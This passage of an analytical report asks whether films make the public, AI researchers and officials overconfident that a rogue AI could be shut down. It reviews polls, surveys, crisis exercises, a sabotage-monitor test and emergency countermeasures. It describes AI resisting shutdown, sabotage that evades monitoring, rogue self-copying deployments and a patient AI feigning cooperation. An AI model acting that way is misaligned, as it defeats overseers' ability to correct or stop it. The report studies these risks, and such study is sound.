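n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). For d = 0.2, roughly the size of the cartoon's effect after a few days, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or 392 people per group. The table converts several effects into percentage points, assuming people's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points.

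| Effect to detect (d) | Change in estimated probability | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 7 points | 128 |
| 0.2 | 4 points | 392 |
| 0.1 | 2 points | 1,568 |
| 0.045 | 0.9 points | 7,743 |

Three groups of 392 would total 1,176 people, fewer than Page and colleagues recruited. If 30% failed to return for the later survey, the researchers would need to start with 560 per group, or 1,680 in all. Testing all three pairs of groups would also increase the chance of a false positive, and a standard correction for that raises the number needed per group from 392 to about 520.

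The last row of the table uses the shift in probability that the climate cartoon produced. An experiment of ordinary size would almost certainly fail to detect a shift that small in beliefs about off switches. The shift would also hardly affect one viewer's calibration, since someone who moves from 60% to 61% is about as accurate as before.

An average can hide larger changes in part of the audience. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that their personalised stories raised the lowest scores most, so fewer people felt that the danger had nothing to do with their lives. A film in which humans defeat a rogue AI might likewise reassure viewers who had thought such an AI unstoppable, without changing the views of those who were already confident. Researchers testing this should therefore compare the full spread of answers as well as the averages.

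A null result would also be hard to interpret because almost all adult participants, including those in the control group, would already have seen machines lose in films many times. One more story of human victory might add nothing to an effect that built up years ago. Stories of human defeat are rarer and might have more influence, so comparing the defeat group with the control group could be more informative. Younger children have seen fewer of these films, so studying them would be a better way to test the effect of a first victory story, if researchers could find a suitable version.

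## How confident are the public and AI researchers that a dangerous AI could be stopped?

Pollsters have mostly found worry among the American public, rather than confidence that somebody could stop a dangerous AI. If underdog-victory stories have made people confident of this, pollsters ought to find many who are. The clearest sign of confidence comes from a small survey of AI researchers, about a third of whom agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

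### What the public expects

In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo, YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true someday. Most thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control (63%) and likely to destroy humanity (53%).

The other 37% thought a loss of control unlikely, though only 10% called it "not likely at all". Even these people may not have believed that an advanced AI could be switched off. The prediction was that AI will become extremely advanced and that humans will then be unable to control it, so someone who doubted the first part would reject the whole prediction whatever they thought about the second. In the same list of predictions, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

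Some of these answers are hard to reconcile. Because 61% and 63% add up to 124%, at least 24% of the sample must have thought both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would become too advanced for humans to control. A few may have been thinking of something that is hard to stop even though it isn't clever, like a computer virus. Others probably judged each prediction quickly and on its own, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what people expect.

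Some people who expect humans to lose control of AI may also be confident that it could be stopped. Film heroes usually lose control of the machine before they beat it, so someone who expects real events to follow a film would call a loss of control likely and the destruction of humanity unlikely. The published totals show only that between 10% and 47% of the sample gave both answers. But someone who expects an uncontrolled AI to run the world without killing anyone would answer the same way, and YouGov didn't ask whether people would regain control.

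A large minority may therefore be overconfident, but the poll is evidence against the view that the public is generally confident humans will stay in control of AI.

Other pollsters have asked how worried people are, which measures perceived threat, not perceived efficacy. In the summer of 2025, 69% of the 1,509 adults in Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) were concerned about AI dominating humans, and 25% were not concerned at all. In September 2026, 73% of respondents in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

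Much of the worry is also about other people. When Quinnipiac University asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. An off switch gives little protection against somebody who controls an AI and wants it to keep running. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, whose staff would probably have to carry out most shutdowns. Someone who thinks an executive would hesitate to shut down a profitable system has reason to doubt shutdown as a safeguard, even if the switch works.

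Public worry about AI can change for reasons that have little to do with films. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups have presumably seen much the same films, so news and party politics more likely explain why only liberals became more worried.

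### Do people think an off switch would work?

No known poll measures how likely the public thinks a shutdown would be to succeed. The nearest is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found that 86% agreed and 6% disagreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the same level of support, and both figures measure whether voters want an off switch rather than whether they expect it to work. The survey question also didn't specify a mechanism, so some voters may have pictured a power cable and others a remote command that withdraws access to the model.

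In the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. Someone certain that engineers could always shut an AI down would have less reason to insist on a demonstration beforehand.

These percentages are probably somewhat inflated, because people tend to agree with statements pollsters give them. The statement about Congress also combines two claims, so a voter who only wanted Congress to act also had to agree that the risk is serious. When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between stricter oversight and a lighter alternative, support for oversight was lower, between 62% and 78%.

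Other polls also show that people want AI kept under control, but not whether they expect it to be. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In a 2025 survey described in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The institute campaigns for limits on such systems. People could support a pause because they think a last-minute rescue would fail, or because they would rather not need one.

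The same survey, published as Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), asked 2,000 adults whether AI can already do various things, such as recommend films, deceive humans or run a successful company. Just under half knew that AI can deceive humans, and even fewer knew that it can take actions to avoid being shut down.

People who don't know that an AI can resist being switched off have a reason to trust the off switch. But films seem an unlikely cause of this gap in their knowledge, since HAL kills to avoid disconnection and Skynet goes to war when its operators try to shut it down. Anyone who took their idea of AI from those films would have answered the question correctly. The people who got it wrong either had not absorbed that part of the plot or, more sensibly, did not apply the films to a question about real systems.

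People who knew more about AI worried more about controlling it. Bryson Gillette divided the sample by how many of 16 questions about AI's abilities each person answered correctly. Among the high scorers, 77% considered the risk of AI systems becoming impossible to control a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 66% of the middle group and 52% of the low scorers. Part of this pattern may come from the test itself, because a pessimist who guesses that AI can already deceive people and avoid shutdown gets two answers right and is also likely to worry about losing control.

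People who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert differed from the high scorers on the test. Among them, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of the low scorers. Confidence about AI therefore seems to be associated with both feeling knowledgeable and lacking knowledge, though people who want fewer restrictions don't necessarily believe that a dangerous AI could be switched off.

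### The reasons people give

An older study by the think tank Rethink Priorities, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, looked at why people dismiss the danger. The statement, published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research organisation, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The researchers asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with it and why, then sorted the written answers of the 31.2% who disagreed into themes.

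Of the 31.2% of the sample who disagreed, only 8.8% mentioned that AI would stay under human control, or about 2.7% of the whole sample. The most common reason, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23.4% simply denied that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it was not a threat yet.

Even the 2.7% includes people who were not thinking of a last resort. Some expected regulation to keep AI safe, and several argued that a machine can only do what people program it to do. But one person, who admitted to not understanding AI well, asked why the computer running it "cannot just be shut off". None of the answers Rethink Priorities quoted under this theme referred to a film in which humans won.

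However, these figures don't measure how many people trust an off switch. People asked to explain an opinion usually give the first reason or two that they think of, so someone may believe a dangerous AI could be unplugged but not mention it. Rethink Priorities also didn't sort the answers of people who agreed with the statement. Someone could want governments to take extinction seriously and still assume that a shutdown would work.

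About 2.9% of those who disagreed, or 0.9% of the sample, dismissed the worry as science fiction, and some said that other people were afraid because they had watched too many films. Those respondents were claiming that fiction makes people too fearful, and they didn't mention the possibility that a film had made them less afraid.

### What AI researchers believe

AI researchers have been asked a more direct question than the public has. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their ratings were most divided on the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". 35% agreed with it, and the average rating was 2.76, slightly toward disagreement.

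The average rating was 2.93 among academics, 2.71 in industry and 1.29 among AI safety researchers. The safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh (1.29 is 9/7), which implies that only seven of them answered. Seven ratings that add up to 9 can't include a 4 or a 5, so none of the seven agreed. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the work.

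The sample has other weaknesses. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Experts who already cared about safety may have been more likely to reply, so the share of AI researchers who are confident in off switches could be higher than 35%. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points.

The wording also matters. A researcher who read "our AIs" as the systems she works with could reasonably agree, because she has stopped such programs many times. If she thought of a future system more capable than its makers, agreeing would be a much bolder prediction. The word "always" makes the statement harder to agree with, since someone who thinks a shutdown would work nine times out of ten ought to disagree. The 35% therefore doesn't measure how many people are 90% or 95% sure.

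Field asked participants how well they knew "scalable oversight", the area of safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

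But the causation could also run the other way, because people who doubt that an off switch would work have more reason to read about oversight. The group familiar with the idea was also small, at about 23% of participants, or 20 people if 87 answered. Fifteen percent of 20 is three people. If all seven safety researchers were among those 20 but none were among the three, the rate among the other 13 would be 23%. A few specialists could therefore account for some of the gap between 15% and 41%.

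The survey included an experiment as well. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. The texts were:

- an excerpt on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell
- a well-known essay by Bill Joy warning about several technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction or superhuman systems, as a baseline

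Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid scenario raised it no more than the other texts did. This is only weak evidence that experts resist vivid writing, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. By the formula used earlier for the missing experiment, a comparison of two groups of 22 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.84 standard deviations, and the average effect of a story on beliefs is about 0.35. Comparing each person's ratings before and after would help somewhat, but the study could still easily have missed an effect of ordinary size. The scenario was also a warning, so it wouldn't show whether a story of human victory makes experts more confident.

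Field didn't measure how much fiction the participants had read or watched, so the survey can't link their trust in off switches to stories. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one participant named the belief that AIs can be turned off if they behave badly. Another named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. The participant who mentioned films blamed them for fear, as members of the public had.

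Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard have interviewed AI researchers about what they read. Such interviews can show which books researchers remember and think important, but not what those researchers would have believed about shutting down an AI if they had read something else.

### Explanations that need no stories

Everyday experience with ordinary computers could lead a researcher or a member of the public to trust the off switch, even without the influence of films. It is the simplest explanation for that trust, and several of the people who told Rethink Priorities that AI would stay under control reasoned this way. They described AI as a machine that people program, and one pointed out that companies already filter what their chatbots produce. Another person, who thought the danger was far away, complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take dictation. These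 people were generalizing from real devices, though advanced AI might behave differently.

Doubt about AI's abilities is another explanation, and more data support it. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adult citizens how AI compares with professionals at 22 tasks, and how it will compare in ten years. Each person rated a random selection of the tasks. The table gives the share who thought AI was somewhat or much better than people at six of them.

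| Task | Better than people now | Better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

Medical diagnosis had the largest rise of the 22 tasks, at nine points. Most people therefore seem to expect a decade of progress to make little difference to how AI compares with professionals. Someone who thinks AI will still be worse than people at running a business in 2036 will naturally expect a team of engineers to outwit it. That forecast may be badly wrong, but it is enough to explain their confidence in the engineers, without any influence from films.

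Such doubts are also common among AI researchers. Only 27% of the participants in Field's survey agreed that existing methods can produce AI that does science better than the best human scientists, and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Those who expected AIs to be tools also tended to agree that we can always turn them off, which makes sense because a tool without goals has no reason to resist. Field called this view "AI as controllable tool" and contrasted it with the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

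Films could still have some influence even if these explanations are right. A viewer who has watched many robots lose gunfights may conclude that machines are clumsy opponents, which would lower her estimate of AI's abilities and raise her confidence in people. Her doubts about AI would then come partly from fiction, even if she gave Siri as the reason.

Guessing may also account for some of the confidence. In the YouGov poll for Yahoo, the shares who thought a loss of control likely and unlikely add up to 100%, so people who didn't know seem to have had to pick one. If desirability bias led some of them to guess that humans would keep control, fewer than the reported 37% expect that outcome. Frightened people may have guessed the opposite, so the size of any such error is unknown.

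A survey could help separate these explanations by asking people to assume that an AI more capable than any human is already acting against human wishes, and then to estimate the chance that somebody could shut it down. People whose confidence comes from doubts about AI's abilities should become much less confident under that assumption. If films have their own effect, people who remember more films in which humans win should still give higher estimates than others with similar views about AI's abilities. No known survey has combined such a question with a measure of what people have watched. Experience with computers and doubts about AI are currently the better-supported explanations because people give them as reasons, although people are often unaware of where their beliefs came from.

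## Do stories shape what policymakers think and do about AI?

If an AI got out of control, a few officials would decide whether to shut down a data centre, so their beliefs could matter more than those of most voters. Journalists have documented two cases in which an American president watched a film about a dangerous computer and later signed a policy on a related subject. Both films seem to have made people in the White House more worried, not more confident. Officials and analysts in crisis exercises have also doubted that they could stop a rogue AI, although the scenarios gave them strong reasons to.

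### Two presidents and two films

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. In *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) used interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what happened next. The next Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his notes, described the plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

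Reagan's question led to a series of studies and, in September 1984, to a classified White House directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). The directive warned that foreign powers were already hacking into computers extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could do the same.

There is good evidence that the film prompted the question, though some of Kaplan's witnesses were recalling a meeting from more than thirty years earlier. The story also doesn't seem to have started as publicity for the film. The Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change* reports that Parkes, one of the film's two writers, learned of its influence only when Kaplan interviewed him.

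The film's contribution to the directive itself is harder to judge. Vessey passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the agency had long been hacking Soviet and Chinese systems, and that other countries could do the same to the United States. Congress was also taking an interest. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found the directive broadly in line with a House subcommittee's recommendations on computer security. The film may therefore have determined when the president took up a problem that experts had already identified.

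One of those experts had helped with the script. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the research organisation RAND, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into networked computers, and few people had listened. When Parkes and his co-writer asked him whether a teenager could plausibly dial into a military computer, he told them some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. Reagan's interest in the film brought Ware's concerns to senior policymakers for the first time.

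Reagan asked whether the plot could happen, and people who knew the systems checked. He did not treat the plot itself as evidence. Yudkowsky was complaining about something different, the habit of citing invented events as if they had happened.

*WarGames* ends with the world safe, but the ending does not seem to have reassured Reagan, who asked about the danger rather than the rescue. However, the directive that followed concerned human hackers, so the case provides little evidence about whether films make leaders confident that people could stop a machine. The film's effect on policy was also limited, because the directive put the NSA in charge of protecting both government and private computers, and Congress passed a law overriding it.

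The evidence about Joe Biden is much weaker. In *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, the Associated Press reporters Boak and O'Brien (2023) wrote that before signing the order on 30 October 2023, Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

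Reed's remark implies that Biden was worried before he saw the film. Boak and O'Brien also described months of meetings, including two at which the cabinet discussed AI and two held by the president's science advisers. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and heard software imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording.

Other outlets presented the film as a cause of the order. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign it, and the AV Club wrote in its headline that he took AI seriously only after seeing the film. Drezner collected six such headlines in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated* and found that none of the articles contained any information about the order that wasn't in the original report. He judged the film's role "modest at best" and suspected that it had affected Reed more than Biden.

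The film Biden watched also ends with the Entity still at large. The heroes trap it in the second part, which came out in 2025, so the first part alone was not an underdog-victory story. The order he signed relied mainly on precautions, such as requiring leading developers to share their safety test results with the government. One would expect this from somebody who wanted to prevent a crisis, but the order would probably have been much the same if he had not seen the film.

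Two cases in which films worried leaders don't show that films never reassure them, because reassurance is harder to document. A president who leaves a film feeling confident has no reason to order a study or sign a directive, so reporters have no action to trace back to the film. Leaders sometimes express such confidence, as President Trump did about rogue AI, but his remark doesn't indicate where it came from.

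### Getting a legislator's attention

Reagan's case suggests that a story can get a politician to look at a problem that experts have failed to make interesting. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested a similar idea in an experiment on American state legislators. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices. Every email invited the legislator to an online seminar about AI policy.

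The researchers randomly assigned six versions of the email. Two told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two served as controls, giving only background on the think tank. Within each type, one version stressed economic and technological competition and the other stressed ethics. The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the links, registered for the seminar or attended it.

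Compared with the background emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 5% of offices had responded to the background email, about 6.4% would have responded to the expert information and 6.7% to the story. Schiff and Schiff concluded that the two approaches worked equally well, which surprised them because AI is a technical subject. Offices were more likely to respond if their state had less experience of AI legislation or if their legislature had more staff and resources.

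The experiment measured attention, not belief in anyone's ability to control AI. A legislator may open a story and disagree with it, and in some offices an assistant probably opened it. The stories also weren't about rogue machines. In their account of the study, Schiff and Schiff describe one about growing competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

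The emails also went out a year before the release of ChatGPT, when many legislators had heard little about AI. A story might have less effect now that they often hear about AI from voters, lobbyists and the news.

Even so, the experiment makes it more plausible that a film could affect policy by influencing which briefings an official reads, without directly changing any of her beliefs. The film Reagan watched prompted him to ask for a briefing. A film that left an official sure that people could always shut a machine down might instead make her see less need for a briefing on what to do if shutdown failed. Researchers could test this by sending some offices a story in which a shutdown works and others a story in which it fails, then counting how many in each group ask for help with emergency planning.

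### When a film makes a danger sound silly

Film references can also make officials less willing to discuss a danger at all. Charli Carpenter, who worked with Kevin Young to survey Americans about autonomous weapons, also studied the campaign to ban such weapons. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and observed their main events.

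She gave an earlier account of the campaign in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). In 2007, journalists were already referring to *The Terminator* in reports on military robots. Established disarmament organisations turned down a group of worried scientists who asked for help, partly for fear that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction. The campaign began only in 2013, six years after scientists first raised the alarm. Science fiction seems to have delayed this campaign for restrictions, although its critics usually complain that it makes people rush to restrict technology.

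Once the campaign had started, its opponents used the films more than its members did. In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Carpenter reports that no campaigner invoked *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in the formal debate. The speakers who mentioned science fiction were defending the weapons and wanted to portray the case against them as hype. One expert opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2*, then promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

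The campaigners briefly adopted the comparison with science fiction and then moved on. They called themselves the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots because the public would understand the name, and their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. In meetings with governments, however, they spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, thought it was effective to mention science fiction once, to get it out of the way, and then turn to the real world.

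Carpenter's evidence shows more about how people use films in arguments than about how films affect their beliefs. Campaigners who want governments to take them seriously have an incentive to say that Hollywood did not influence them. Carpenter also focused on advocates, so she did not measure whether the image from *Terminator 2* made any delegate less worried.

Her account still identifies an effect that differs from both fear and false confidence. A diplomat who hears a warning about autonomous weapons and thinks of *The Terminator* may give the warning less attention because it sounds childish. Like someone who trusts the off switch, she would not prepare for it to fail. But she may have no opinion about whether a shutdown would work, and a better estimate of its chances would not change her behaviour unless she first took the danger seriously.

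Defence officials also use such references among themselves. A summary of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* calls them "rhetorical repertoires", stock images for explaining what is at stake. The concern is that picturing a war of Terminators distracts officials from duller uses of AI that will arrive sooner, such as sorting data and supporting commanders' decisions. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about conversations that start from a film.

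### Officials without an easy victory

Crisis exercises put officials in plots similar to those of films, where the writer decides whether the heroes' plan works, but the exercises don't guarantee a way out. The most relevant exercise is a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at RAND report on four runs of it.

Each run was designed to last two hours. Players took the roles of the US president's senior national security officials, and a facilitator led the meeting as the National Security Advisor. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide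 and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

Players in every run wanted to shut down systems that the attackers might have infected. Once they knew they were facing a rogue AI, they also wanted to attack it. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of energy. They soon found obstacles to these and other plans.

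| What players wanted to do | What they lacked |
|---|---|
| Shut down infected robots, vehicles and machinery | A way to target the riskiest systems, and arrangements with the companies that make and run them, some of them abroad |
| Unplug vital infrastructure before the AI reached it | A list of what was most vulnerable and a safe way to disconnect it |
| Attack the AI | A method they expected to work |
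| Coordinate with companies and other governments | Communications the AI had not compromised, and a prepared channel to China |

Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, because an AI that controls a machine's software might also control a software switch. Many players thought existing capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response to a rogue AI this widespread might be nearly impossible. They put more faith in preparations such as backup systems and a detailed plan.

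The players also needed to know who had launched the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. Film audiences usually learn early on that the machine is the villain, so the heroes rarely have to choose between plans that would be disastrous if they were wrong about the enemy.

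These players thought of last-resort countermeasures straight away, as film heroes do, but did not assume that any of them would work. This is weaker evidence against the claim about underdog victories than it first appears, because the scenario accounts for much of their pessimism. RAND's researchers had decided in advance that the AI would already be all over the world, and players gave that spread as their reason. An official could doubt that anyone could stop this particular AI and still be confident about stopping one in a single data centre.

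The game also gave the players some of their ideas. They discussed courses of action that their fictional staff presented, and the scenario for the first half already mentioned shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. Their interest in shutdowns therefore cannot show that they got the idea from films or anything else in their past.

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 took part in the same run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and in one run they outnumbered officials 11 to one. Many of the officials had worked on AI or shown an interest in it, so they may have doubted emergency measures more than their colleagues would. Smith and colleagues also describe what "many" players said without giving counts, and they changed the scenario slightly between runs.

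*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a second set of exercises, which involved senior officials throughout. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, and ran one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet ministers in each. The threat came from criminals rather than a rogue AI. They were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

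In the first half, the government could at least put pressure on FlowGPT's developer. The second half removed that option by introducing an equally capable rival with few safety constraints and open weights, which anyone could download and run. Shutting down the company that made it would not stop the copies people had already downloaded. The officials therefore faced one of the problems a self-copying AI would create, even though no machine in the scenario was acting on its own.

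Their proposals included restricting access to the AI model and simulating attacks on vital systems to find weak points. They also debated whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. But they had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about what they were facing instead of responding. They did not know how exposed their own infrastructure was, and depended on the developer for information about the model's risks.

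The officials also had a political reason to hesitate. Acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product, and damaging a company it regarded as a strategic asset. Film heroes seldom have this conflict of interest, because by the final scene everyone wants the machine off. A real off switch could work perfectly and still fail to prevent harm if ministers took too long to use it. Estimates of the chance of a successful shutdown should therefore include the chance that officials order it in time. If the switch works 90% of the time and officials order the shutdown in time in half of all cases, the chance of success is 45%.

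Role play is a limited guide to how officials would behave in a real emergency. Players in a two-hour exercise don't risk losing their jobs or causing a real power cut, so they may be bolder than they would be in office. They may also be more cautious, because they know the second half usually brings bad news. RAND's researchers describe such games as a way to discover which questions matter when a problem is poorly understood, and they have not used them to estimate how often a response would succeed.

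The published findings from both sets of exercises don't include how confident the players were beforehand. We therefore can't distinguish an official who began the exercise believing that someone could always shut down an AI, and left doubting it, from one who had doubted it for years. Before the briefing, researchers could ask each player how likely it is that someone could shut down an advanced AI, and which films about AI they remember best. This would take a few minutes and provide the first direct data on whether officials who remember more human victories are also more confident.

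## Is confidence in last-resort measures too high?

A belief picked up from a film may still be true. Viewers of *The Terminator* might conclude that a powerful machine would resist a shutdown, and many safety researchers expect the same. Someone who discovers that their confidence in off switches came from films should look for better evidence rather than simply adopt the opposite belief. Judging that confidence to be too high also requires some idea of how high it should be.

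Nobody has yet had to stop an AI more capable than its makers, so confidence in last-resort measures has to be judged by other evidence, such as how people have fared against weaker AI systems and how specialists rate particular emergency measures.

A contradiction between a person's estimates also reveals a mistake, even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose someone gives an emergency shutdown a 90% chance of success, but gives a 70% chance that anyone would notice the rogue AI in time. At least one figure is wrong, because people can't shut down an AI they haven't noticed. But removing the contradiction could make her estimates less accurate, if she does it by becoming more confident that someone would notice.

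### Reasons for doubt

An AI that plans ahead would expect people to try to shut it down, and could take precautions before they tried. A last resort is therefore more likely to work the earlier people notice that they need it.

Scribner reports a test of the automated monitoring that Anthropic uses to spot sabotage by its own models. In ten trials with 40 simulated attacks, the monitor caught eight attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 in only some trials. Its average catch rate per trial must therefore have been between 23% and 47%. Real sabotage might be easier or harder to spot, and the test concerned an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Even an off switch that always works would be little help if staff learned of the danger less than half the time.

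An AI may also run in many places. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* points out. A company can stop its own model in all its data centres with one decision, but it can't do that for copies a rogue AI has made on machines the company doesn't control.

Stopping such copies might require internet-wide measures. Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND, told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice.

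The most destructive measure is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer found it highly uncertain whether this would disable enough of the AI's computers. The pulse could also wreck the power grids people depend on, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack on them. Shutting down the global internet would be hard because the network has many alternative routes. A shutdown would at best contain the AI without destroying it, and people would have to organise the rest of the response without the internet.

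The last option is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or remove it from infected machines. Vermeer thought this more likely to work than the other options, partly because defenders could give their programs whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to use whatever capacity it could find. But such programs don't yet exist, and one independent enough to win might also escape human control.

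Vermeer concluded that existing tools probably offer no reliable way to stop an AI that has spread worldwide. He thought governments should above all prevent such a crisis, but should also plan with other countries in advance so that they could respond faster and less destructively.

Vermeer's pessimism applies to an extreme case, in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and can survive without people to maintain its equipment. He deliberately left out local steps, such as cutting power to data centres, and said they were probably critical to any overall strategy. He also did not estimate the odds of success for any option. The players who doubted their chances in RAND's crisis exercises were also facing an AI that had already spread. All of Vermeer's conclusions are therefore compatible with confidence about stopping an AI in one building.

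Drastic measures are also less likely to be useful because they harm people, so officials will want to be fairly sure of the danger before they act. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that shutting down the internet would do a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe and has a 30% chance of preventing it. The shutdown is worth ordering only if the chance that the catastrophe is coming exceeds 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%. If the shutdown had a 90% chance of working, the threshold would be about 11%. A less reliable measure therefore requires stronger evidence of danger, and by the time officials have that evidence, the AI may have spread further.

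### Reasons for confidence

One reason for confidence is that the person or organisation that deployed an AI agent can stop it by denying it access to computing resources, as Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, explained in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026). Engineers do this with ordinary programs every day. It should work on an agent that has no copies elsewhere and no influence over the people who control its access.

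AI also depends on equipment and people that are hard to replace. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that developers train large models on special chips that are scarce and extremely difficult to make. The chips need electricity, and people have to repair the power lines and replace broken machines. An AI that destroyed its human maintainers before it could do without them would soon stop working. Scribner describes a 2024 proposal for chips that work only with valid authorisation, which would let regulators cut off an AI's computing power. Engineers would first have to make the technology harder to tamper with, and the countries with access to such chips would need to agree to use it.

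This dependence makes an early attack less likely to succeed, but it also gives a patient AI a reason to cooperate until it no longer needs people. The dependence is most reassuring if dangerous systems fail while they are still weak, and if somebody notices.

Some evidence suggests that early failures would be weak. For its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), these agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, operating without permission, but could not have made them highly robust. A company that found such a deployment would have had a good chance of ending it. But METR's study covers only four weeks, from mid-February to mid-March 2026, and developers have built much more capable models since.

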